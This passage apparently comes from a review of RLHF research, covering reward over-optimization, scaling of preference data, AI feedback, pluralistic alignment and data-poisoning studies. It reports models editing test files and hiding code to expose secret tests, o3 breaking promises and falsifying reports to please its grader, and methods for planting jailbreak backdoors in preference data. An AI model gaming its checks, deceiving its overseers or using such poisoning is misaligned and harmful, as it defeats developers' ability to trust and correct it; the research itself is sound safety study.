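The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the true score measured in standard deviations, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, which a developer reaches by picking the highest-scoring of about 1,400 responses. Beyond that point true quality falls, and at d = 5 the gain would be zero. A better reward model with b = 0.15 would raise the peak gain to 1.67 and move it to d = 3.3, but reaching it would take about 180,000 responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

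Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with the reward model's size, while b fell smoothly. More comparisons also raised the true score and reduced over-optimization, though the researchers found no equally neat formula for this. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much new data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once didn't help.

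The popular KL penalty did not change the true score at any given distance from the starting model, so it acted only like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their formula also predicts a benefit from buying fresh labels, though they did not test this. If a developer splits reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by b·d·log k, provided that a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up.

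Over-optimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The curve fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the evidence for over-optimization under DPO is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact formula.

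In all of these experiments a model supplied the "truth", so they measure the errors a reward model makes when it imitates its labels, but not the errors in the labels themselves. When raters reward confident mistakes, even a reward model that imitates them perfectly can train a model to make those mistakes.

### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of m draws beats the average by at most √(2 log m) standard deviations. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, the labels can't help anyone find a response much better than the best of those. The gain, in standard deviations, therefore cannot exceed

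√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M)),

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The limit is lower still if most of the labelled responses have no bearing on the prompt at hand.

With 1,000 comparisons and no limit on K, the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons would raise it by 38%, to 5.4, and doubling the original 3.9 would take about 8 trillion. The formula also suggests that K, which limits how far the policy can move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

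The researchers then tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true score each could reach. With error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It still explained about 95% or more after they added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the data could not show which fitted better. The practical difference is small, because under either rule each tenfold increase in data adds no more than the previous one.

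This result may not hold for human feedback in general, because no people supplied labels and the theory assumes that the developer picks all the pairs in advance. Collecting new batches of pairs from the latest model would concentrate the labels on better responses, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Which comparisons a laboratory adds also matters. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. For the same total amount of data, covering more questions worked better than adding more solutions to each. More data does not always help in the reinforcement learning stage. In an experiment in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers used a selection method to choose new training data. When they raised the share of new data from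 10% to 20% or 50%, overall performance fell noticeably, which they took as a sign that good training prompts are scarce.

### Larger models

Hou and colleagues also trained more than 20 models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters to see how much the rest of the process gains from scale. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score rose steadily, but results on mathematics and programming tests improved early and then almost levelled off, even though the researchers had more than 200,000 prompts. Generating four responses per prompt instead of one helped, but going from four to sixteen added little.

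Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern, and also that a larger policy did not over-optimize any more than a small one. Larger policies probably gain less partly because they start out better and have less room to improve, so the result is weaker evidence against RLHF than it first appears.

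Enlarging the reward model from 9 to 32 billion parameters gave mixed results. The average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 50.7 before reinforcement learning to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. On AlignBench, a test of general response quality, the smaller reward model led to a better score. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had learned the noise in people's preferences. Most of their reward-model data came from mathematics and code, where labels recorded whether an answer was correct, so the improvements are stronger evidence about learning correctness than about learning people's preferences.

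### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same split in a much larger project, *WorldPM*. They needed more comparisons than anyone could afford to commission, so they used votes from public forums. They paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as preferred. This gave about 15 million comparisons, roughly ten times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. They trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on these comparisons and tested the models on other data.

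| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a planted factual error | Steady improvement at every model size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution to a mathematics problem | Consistent improvement only in the 72-billion-parameter model |
| Subjective | Predicting votes on Chatbot Arena | Little or no improvement, and sometimes worse results |

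Style explains part of the subjective result. Early in training, the reward models relied heavily on length. They predicted Chatbot Arena votes correctly 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when voters had preferred the shorter one. With more data, the models relied less on length, but voters kept favoring long and heavily formatted responses. Once the researchers controlled for length and formatting, the largest model predicted the votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one. More training data still didn't help, which Wang and colleagues call an open question.

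Disagreement among people also limits how accurately a reward model can predict their votes. If 70% of voters prefer one response in every pair, a model that gives each response a single score can predict at most 70% of individual votes, by always picking the majority's favourite. More data can bring the model closer to that limit but not past it. The best reward model in the project predicted 69% of the Chatbot Arena votes, though nobody knows the exact limit for that dataset.

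Forum votes can still replace some paid labels. Alibaba's Qwen team further trained two versions of the 72-billion-parameter model, one with forum training and one without, on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. Forum training raised accuracy on a coding test from 61% to 69%, and on Chatbot Arena votes from 65% to 67%. With 800,000 comparisons, the advantage shrank to about one point on each. The team also added the model to its own RLHF process and reported gains of 4% to 8% on internal tests.

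### Model labels in place of human ones

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They asked it to answer harmful requests, criticize its answers according to a written principle, and rewrite them. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers and had it produce pairs of responses. Another model then judged which response in each pair better fit a principle picked at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

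This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm with no human labels. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never gave evasive answers.

The comparison was not quite even. The raters who produced Anthropic's older human labels had often rewarded evasive refusals. For the new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels therefore lost points for behaviour that earlier raters had encouraged. Some of the improvement came from changing the goal, and human raters with new instructions might have achieved that part too, though more slowly and at greater cost.

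Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They kept the training method the same and changed only whether people or a language model labelled the pairs of responses. The largest version of PaLM 2 provided the model labels, and the smallest was the policy. Since a model may favour whichever response comes first, they showed the labelling model every pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then evaluated the trained models.

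| Task and measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In direct comparisons, people chose the model trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimated that the model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

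On summaries, the judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time. This figure covers only pairs on which the human rater was confident, which are easier, so it isn't directly comparable with the 73% to 77% agreement that OpenAI had reported among people. Agreement fell to 74% with a medium-sized judge and 63% with the smallest. Even with the smallest judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

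In a further experiment, the researchers dropped the reward model and had the judge score each response from 1 to 10 during training. This worked better than training a reward model on the same judge's labels, and people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a general-purpose judge, unlike a reward model, does not become outdated as the policy changes.

These experiments show that, on short tasks most people can judge, a model can replace the kind of rater laboratories were hiring from 2020 to 2022. They do not show that a model can replace a specialist with plenty of time, and Lee and colleagues recommend using trained human experts in areas such as medicine and law.

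### Whether AI feedback solved the cost problem

At Lambert's estimated prices, labels for Anthropic's 182,831 comparisons about harm would cost under $2,000 from a model, instead of more than $180,000 from people. Changing the labeling criteria is also cheaper with model labels. When Anthropic's model began to lecture users and add stock phrases such as "you are valued" to its replies, the researchers rewrote some of the labeling model's principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions and buy a new dataset.

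The same episode was a case of over-optimization, so changing the source of the labels does not remove that problem. Bai and colleagues also still depended on people. They needed human comparisons to make the first model helpful, and their reward model learned helpfulness entirely from human labels. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests. Anthropic collected another 18,409 human comparisons to test 24 versions of the models. Researchers chose the 16 principles in what they described as an ad hoc way, and they thought a wider group of people should choose them in future.

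The judging model also has biases from its own training, and Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback may pass them on to new models and amplify them. More labels from the same judge can't correct these biases. Suppose people prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker 70% of the time, but a judge prefers it 80% of the time. A million of the judge's labels would give an estimate very close to 80%, while a random sample of 400 human labels would usually give one within five points of 70%.

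This suggests combining many model labels, for coverage, with a smaller human sample to measure and correct the judge's bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work proving that such a mixture can recover people's preferences under certain conditions. However, Lee and colleagues got no better results from combining the two kinds of label than from human labels alone, although they tried only a few ways of combining them.

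AI feedback has therefore shifted the work from labelling to choosing principles, selecting a judge and checking its decisions. This costs much less, but it lets a handful of people make choices that used to be spread across dozens or hundreds of raters.

### Rubrics and automatic checks

According to Lambert, developers first used AI feedback to label pairs, then to evaluate finished models, and more recently to grade responses against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. With rubrics, developers can use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no answer key.

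A rubric for the panicking speaker might give points for acknowledging the stress, suggesting a practical step and keeping the reply short. A judging model checks each item, and the reward is the total. Suppose both replies include a practical step, but only the warm one acknowledges the stress and only the blunt one is short. The warm reply wins if acknowledging stress is worth two points and brevity one, and the blunt reply wins if those values are swapped. A rubric has the advantage over a reward model of making this weighting visible, but someone still has to choose it. The policy can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion, for example by opening every reply with a sentence of sympathy.

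Automatic checks depend less on a judge's opinion. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of kinds of feedback, describes these checks as usually low in noise but limited to work that a program can check. Programs can't check most matters of taste and value.

Training on checkable work may not carry over well even to other technical tasks. Hou and colleagues automatically scored each intermediate step of mathematics solutions by measuring how often attempts continued from that step reached the right answer. Reward models trained on these scores were consistently better at picking correct mathematics solutions. Results were inconsistent on programming and science questions, for which the researchers had no such step-by-step labels.

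Models can also cheat on the checks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. In June 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Such checks remove the rater's errors, but a model can still pass a test without doing what the developer wanted.

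### Models that side with their grader

Model judges and automatic checks allow far more reinforcement learning than human raters could support, so models get far more practice at satisfying a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to aim for the grader's approval rather than for doing the task properly. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards proper work.

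The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. Both copies then took a coding test that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish the task.

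This test used two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version did what it believed the grader wanted in both cases. It had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the 9% rate is more striking. The model became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though its documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

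Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests and four versions of o3, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or leadership, while its choices between users and leadership changed little. They also tested the two models Redwood had trained. Learning to cheat on tests had raised the grader's influence over one coding habit from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

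The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the size of the trend varied from test to test. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The documents described an automatic code grader, so the experiment shows little about training on conversations scored by people or reward models. Højmark and colleagues think a chat model might become most sensitive to what its graders reward in conversation, but they did not test one.

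If the effect does extend to preference training, more labels alone would not remove it. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward already gets the highest score, so more labels of the same kind would not correct it. Developers would need cases where the grader's verdict differs from what they intended, and a way to recognize those cases without relying on the grader.

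## Training experiments that try to keep disagreement

Preference training usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. This is harmless if the lost answers were bad, but it matters if they expressed views that many people hold. Researchers have measured this loss and tried several ways to prevent it.

### What happens to variety

Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate summaries of Reddit posts. They trained it further with RLHF, using the human comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project. Before and after this step, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries,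 showed no meaningful difference.

Summaries of the same post should agree, so their similarity is not evidence that RLHF removed viewpoints. But summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model had settled into one style. This didn't happen when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the original model, so the reward model alone cannot explain it.

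Both quality and variety fell when Robert Kirk's team strengthened the KL penalty, even though a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its more varied starting point. Variety also has to be weighed against quality, because GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries to be better, even on news articles, which were not in that model's training data.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, showed that the KL penalty can itself distort the balance between views, even if the reward model is perfect. When β is 1, the trained policy's odds between two responses are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker, and the policy chooses only between the warm and blunt replies:

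| Starting model gives the warm reply | Trained policy gives the warm reply |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 21% |

The policy matches the raters only in the first row. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which one side's answer practically disappears. The last row shows that the majority can lose too, because the penalty favours whatever the starting model tended to write. Changing β doesn't solve the problem, because a larger β preserves more of the starting model's leanings and a smaller one exaggerates the raters' majority.

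Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unpredictable output. The policy then maximizes the average of r(y) − log policy(y). The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to e^(r(y)), so it produces the warm reply 70% of the time, whatever the starting model did. Applied to every possible response, the bonus would also encourage gibberish, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so the researchers limited it to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model.

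They tested this on Llama 2 with Anthropic's public comparisons. The gap between the policy's and the reward model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses fell from 2.23 to 1.57. However, the responses more than doubled in length, and entropy, the paper's measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The training also targeted the reward model's predictions, not a measured split among people.

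The test compared individual texts, but a model can express the same view in many ways, and it usually gives a long text a far lower probability than a short one. A large difference in probability between two texts therefore does not prove that the model has dropped a view. Opinion polls provide more direct evidence. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar's finding that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

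### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that some of the lost variety may end up inside single, longer answers. They asked Llama 2 the same 434 contested yes-or-no questions, five times each, before and after its chat training. Before the training, the model mostly took one side. Afterwards, its answers were about eleven times as long and much more often presented both sides, though its five answers to a question resembled one another more. When an earlier answer contained something the chat model left out, GPT-4 usually rated that earlier answer unhelpful.

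The "Overton" in their title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that are acceptable in public debate. A user who reads both sides learns more than one who gets a single side at random, so the change could be an improvement. But it isn't an improvement for every question in the experiment, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. GPT-4 was the judge, and as a preference-trained model it may undervalue the same material that chat training removes. The chat training included imitation of examples as well as RLHF, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

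Few researchers have tried to produce answers that cover a range of views. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers on pluralistic alignment by goal, counting some more than once, and only 4 of the 38 resulting entries had this goal. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to train models for it directly.

### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

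The simplest remedy is to stop discarding minority votes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that training on labels that preserved raters' disagreement reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on majority votes did. Five-point ratings also reduced it about 22% more than yes-or-no labels did. Preserving disagreement therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, but a drop in toxic output doesn't show that the model treats minority views more fairly.

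Distributional preference learning changes the reward model instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues had it output an average and a spread for each response. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the predicted chance of winning is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²)).

If A's average is 1 higher than its opponent's and both spreads are 0.5, A should win 92% of comparisons. If opinions of A have a spread of 3 instead, it should win only 63%. An ordinary reward model would treat the second case as a small difference in quality. The distributional model can distinguish the two cases by using comparisons with many opponents, because a divisive response wins a moderate share of comparisons against good and bad responses alike.

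The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model detected the mixture without being told which labels were which. The responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The cautious score in the last row is the value at the bottom 1% of a response's predicted range.

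| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from using the spread of scores cautiously, since the average score did worse than an ordinary reward model. The raters were real, but they disagreed because they had different instructions, not different values. A cautious score penalizes any response that some raters strongly dislike, which is sensible for harmful content but would favour bland answers on contested questions.

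### Several reward models

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed MaxMin-RLHF alongside their impossibility theorem. It trains the policy to serve whichever group is worst off according to its reward models. The groups don't have to be specified in advance, because the method repeatedly assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refits each model to its assigned raters.

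The demonstration used film reviews and two groups, a majority that only wanted the reviews to be positive and a minority that only wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model, produced very positive reviews that did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity. Chakraborty and colleagues report that MaxMin-RLHF did better than existing methods, both on GPT-2 and on the larger Tulu2-7B. These two goals are easy to combine because a review can be both short and positive, but real conflicts of value may leave no way to satisfy both groups.

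The method also depends on comparing scores between groups, but raters' choices between replies don't determine a common scale for those scores. Suppose one group picks the warm reply 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time. If each group's scores are centred on zero, the worst-off group does best when the policy gives each reply half the time. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 1 to all of the first group's scores fits its choices equally well. That group now looks better off, and with a negligible KL penalty the policy would give the warm reply only 27% of the time.

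Pairwise calibrated rewards avoid this problem by counting the weighted votes of a set of reward models instead of comparing scores. When raters split 70 to 30, a single reward model has to put all its weight on one side, which gives a squared error of at least 0.09. A set can avoid this error by dividing its votes. To build a set, Halpern and colleagues repeatedly trained a new reward model on the existing models' errors and added it with a suitable weight. The resulting sets matched raters' splits better than the best possible single reward function of this kind.

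This approach doesn't require developers to know who the raters are, but it requires several raters for each pair of responses, which many laboratories have been unwilling to pay for. A set of reward models that matches the overall split among raters could also include one that ranks responses in a way almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues proved that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of accuracy, though the bound on that loss is loose unless the original set was very accurate.

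### Adapting to one person

A model can also learn what each user wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), by Poddar and colleagues, adds a hidden variable to the reward model to represent a person's tastes. A second network estimates this variable from a few of the person's comparisons, and the reward model uses the estimate to score responses for that person.

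A simplified example shows why a few comparisons could be enough. Suppose 80% of people pick warm replies over blunt ones 90% of the time, and the other 20% do so 10% of the time. A new user starts with a 20% chance of being in the smaller group. If they pick a blunt reply, the chance rises to 69%, and after a second blunt choice it is 95%. Real tastes vary in many more ways, so learning them takes more questions.

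Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that this method requires knowing which rater supplied each training label and requires every new user to answer the same number of questions. They add that the model is prone to ignoring the hidden variable, which stops personalization from working.

Kalra and colleagues' own method uses the differences between chosen and rejected options to look for a few main directions along which preferences differ. A new user answers some questions, and the system works out how much weight to give each direction. The training labels can be anonymous, and the number of questions can vary. The method predicted users' preferences more accurately than Poddar's and took much less computing. But it was tested on simulated control tasks, such as driving, where built-in goals like speed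 and avoiding collisions stood in for conflicting human preferences, so the results are limited evidence of how it would work in conversations on religion or politics.

### Describing a group without asking it

Language models learn a great deal from their training text about what different groups think. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, use this knowledge in place of human labels. They name a group, such as people from Turkey or US Republicans, and have a model guess the group's answers to a list of questions. The method then revises the guesses until each is as predictable as possible from the others. The revised guesses go into a prompt as examples, so the model doesn't need retraining.

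The researchers compared these guesses with labels based on what people had actually said:

| Test | Guessed labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in each country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Answers of US political groups | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Responses preferred by different types of user | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| How well written answers represented political groups (0 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

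The consistency of the guesses mattered more than their accuracy. When the researchers made them less consistent but equally accurate overall, results on the two opinion surveys fell by about eight percentage points.

The method improved results a lot for Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. Democrats and Republicans gained, but Independents did not. Groups poorly represented in the model's training data tended to benefit least. Asking people the questions on which the model was least certain helped these groups.

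The country test counts an answer as correct if it matches the most common one, so a model could score perfectly while leaving out everyone in the country who disagrees. Searching for consistency could make this worse, since it may give a group more consistent opinions than its members hold. The lack of improvement for Independents, whose views are especially mixed, fits that concern.

### What personalization costs

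Dividing people into finer groups requires more data. If a survey of 1,000 people is divided by sex, five age bands and four religions, the average group has 25 people, and an estimate near 50% could be off by 20 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani warn that very fine divisions can lead developers to mistake such noise for real differences.

Learning each person's preferences directly avoids guessing them from demographics, but it creates a privacy problem. A profile that predicts which answers someone likes may also reveal their religion, politics or health worries. Anonymous training labels protect the original raters, but the system still has to learn about each new user.

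Personalization can also encourage flattery. When everyone trains one reward model and a tenth of raters share a misconception, the rest outvote them. A reward model for a single user has no other raters to correct it. It may learn that this user likes hearing that vaccines are dangerous, while another user's model learns the opposite, so the two get different accounts of the same facts. Halpern and colleagues warn of echo chambers and keep their sets of reward models small, partly to avoid tailoring answers too closely. A developer could limit personalization to tone and advice, but someone would have to decide which questions count as factual.

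Even a model that can express many views may not show them to users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a chat window can reduce varied output to a single view. For example, if a product samples one of several policies for each request, a user who asks once sees only one perspective and may not know others exist.

### When one answer must serve everyone

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Suppose 30% of people think a model should answer a dangerous request and 70% think it should refuse. If the model matched this split by answering 30% of the time, anyone who asked five times would have an 83% chance of getting the answer, which is not a fair compromise. Letting users choose their own policy would be worse, because the people most likely to misuse the information would choose the permissive one.

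A developer can involve the public in writing such rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consulted about 1,000 Americans. Participants proposed rules for an AI's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a set of principles, and trained a model on them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

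The participants were real people who disagreed with each other, and anyone can read and criticize the principles, which is hard to do with a reward model. But the process did not keep the disagreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls it a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants supported govern everyone. The researchers who grouped and reworded the statements also had some influence over the result. And a model does not necessarily follow each principle it was trained on. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow their principles.

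## Poisoning experiments on preference data

A training method that preserves minority labels will also preserve dishonest ones, because a label does not show whether the rater meant it. In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how feasible such poisoning was. Several teams have since trained models on deliberately corrupted comparisons and measured the effects. Most tried to plant a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a cue called the trigger appears in the prompt.

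### A malicious rater

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an attacker who works as a rater, adds a secret trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful response to those prompts as better. If the attack works, the trained model complies with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

To simulate this, the researchers altered some of the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset. They then trained reward models on the altered data and checked how often each one scored the safer response higher. These are the results for the reward model with 7 billion parameters:

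| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 75% | 42% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74% | 38% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74% | 28% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74% | 27% |

A reward model that reversed all its judgements when the trigger was present would score 27%, so 212 comparisons produced about two-thirds of the largest possible effect. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would not have noticed the poisoning. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was about as easy to poison.

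The finished language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained policies against the poisoned reward models and collected their answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored how harmful the answers were. The planted behaviour appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the share that had misled the reward model. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to the attack and thought that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker.

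When the attacker poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, a lower poisoning rate of 3% was enough for that topic, but the attack carried over poorly to others.

### Why two training stages help the defender

In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, an attacker who can add examples can write the harmful answer directly. A malicious rater in RLHF has less control, because the policy writes its own answers during reinforcement learning. For the attack to work, a prompt containing the trigger has to appear during this training, the policy has to produce a harmful answer to it, and the reward model has to score that answer highly.

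The policy may very rarely earn the reward the attacker intended. Suppose 0.5% of the prompts contain the trigger and the policy answers 2% of those harmfully. Only one answer in 10,000 then earns that reward, while nearly all the other training encourages harmless behaviour. Poisoning 5% of the prompts raises this to one in 1,000.

Even that calculation assumes that the developer reuses the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr did. With fresh prompts, the trigger might never appear during that stage. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the robustness they found also comes from frequent disagreement among raters, which means RLHF already has to cope with many labels that look wrong.

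But if poisoning succeeds, the second stage can also spread the harmful behaviour to other topics. The policy gave harmful answers on topics that were absent from the poisoned data, which did not happen when the researchers used the same data for supervised fine-tuning alone.

### When the policy already shows the behaviour

The second stage protects the developer much less if the policy often produces the attacker's preferred answer before reinforcement learning begins. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested this with an attacker who adds comparisons to a public dataset and waits for developers to download it. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular company, group or organization favourably or unfavourably, without needing a trigger in the prompt.

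This attacker has two advantages over a malicious rater. They write the responses as well as the labels, and the developer uses the poisoned data twice, first as example answers for the policy and then to train the reward model. The researchers added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to a Reddit dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). In each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, an 11-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest score.

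The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, meaning that the intended mentions became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of answers. In ten of the twelve cases where the attacker wanted favourable mentions, they appeared in at least 95% of answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed in 3% of answers or fewer.

A short calculation shows how the rounds can amplify a rare behaviour. If 5% of a model's answers mention the target, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is

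1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

A reward model that always favours such answers would therefore select one for about 80% of prompts, and the policy would learn to imitate them. If only 0.1% of answers mentioned the target, the reward model would select one for 3% of prompts. This fits Baumgärtner and colleagues' observation that the attack succeeded in every case where the policy mentioned the target in the intended way more than 5.3% of the time before the first round.

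The result is alarming partly because the effect is so obvious, but even a casual check would catch a model that praises the same soft drink in 95% of its answers, including those where the drink is irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that a real attacker might want mentions only on certain prompts, which they did not test.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who could alter the examples in the supervised stage, the comparisons in the preference stage, or both. The attackers wanted the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The researchers used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and judged the final answers by hand.

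Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught the model to refuse, or about 90 examples, made it comply with more than 90% of requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training, with either full RLHF or DPO, then reduced that rate almost to zero. Poisoning only the preference comparisons also failed under full RLHF, even when 5% of them were poisoned. When both the refusal examples and the comparisons were poisoned, the backdoor reached the final model. A developer who tested each stage separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

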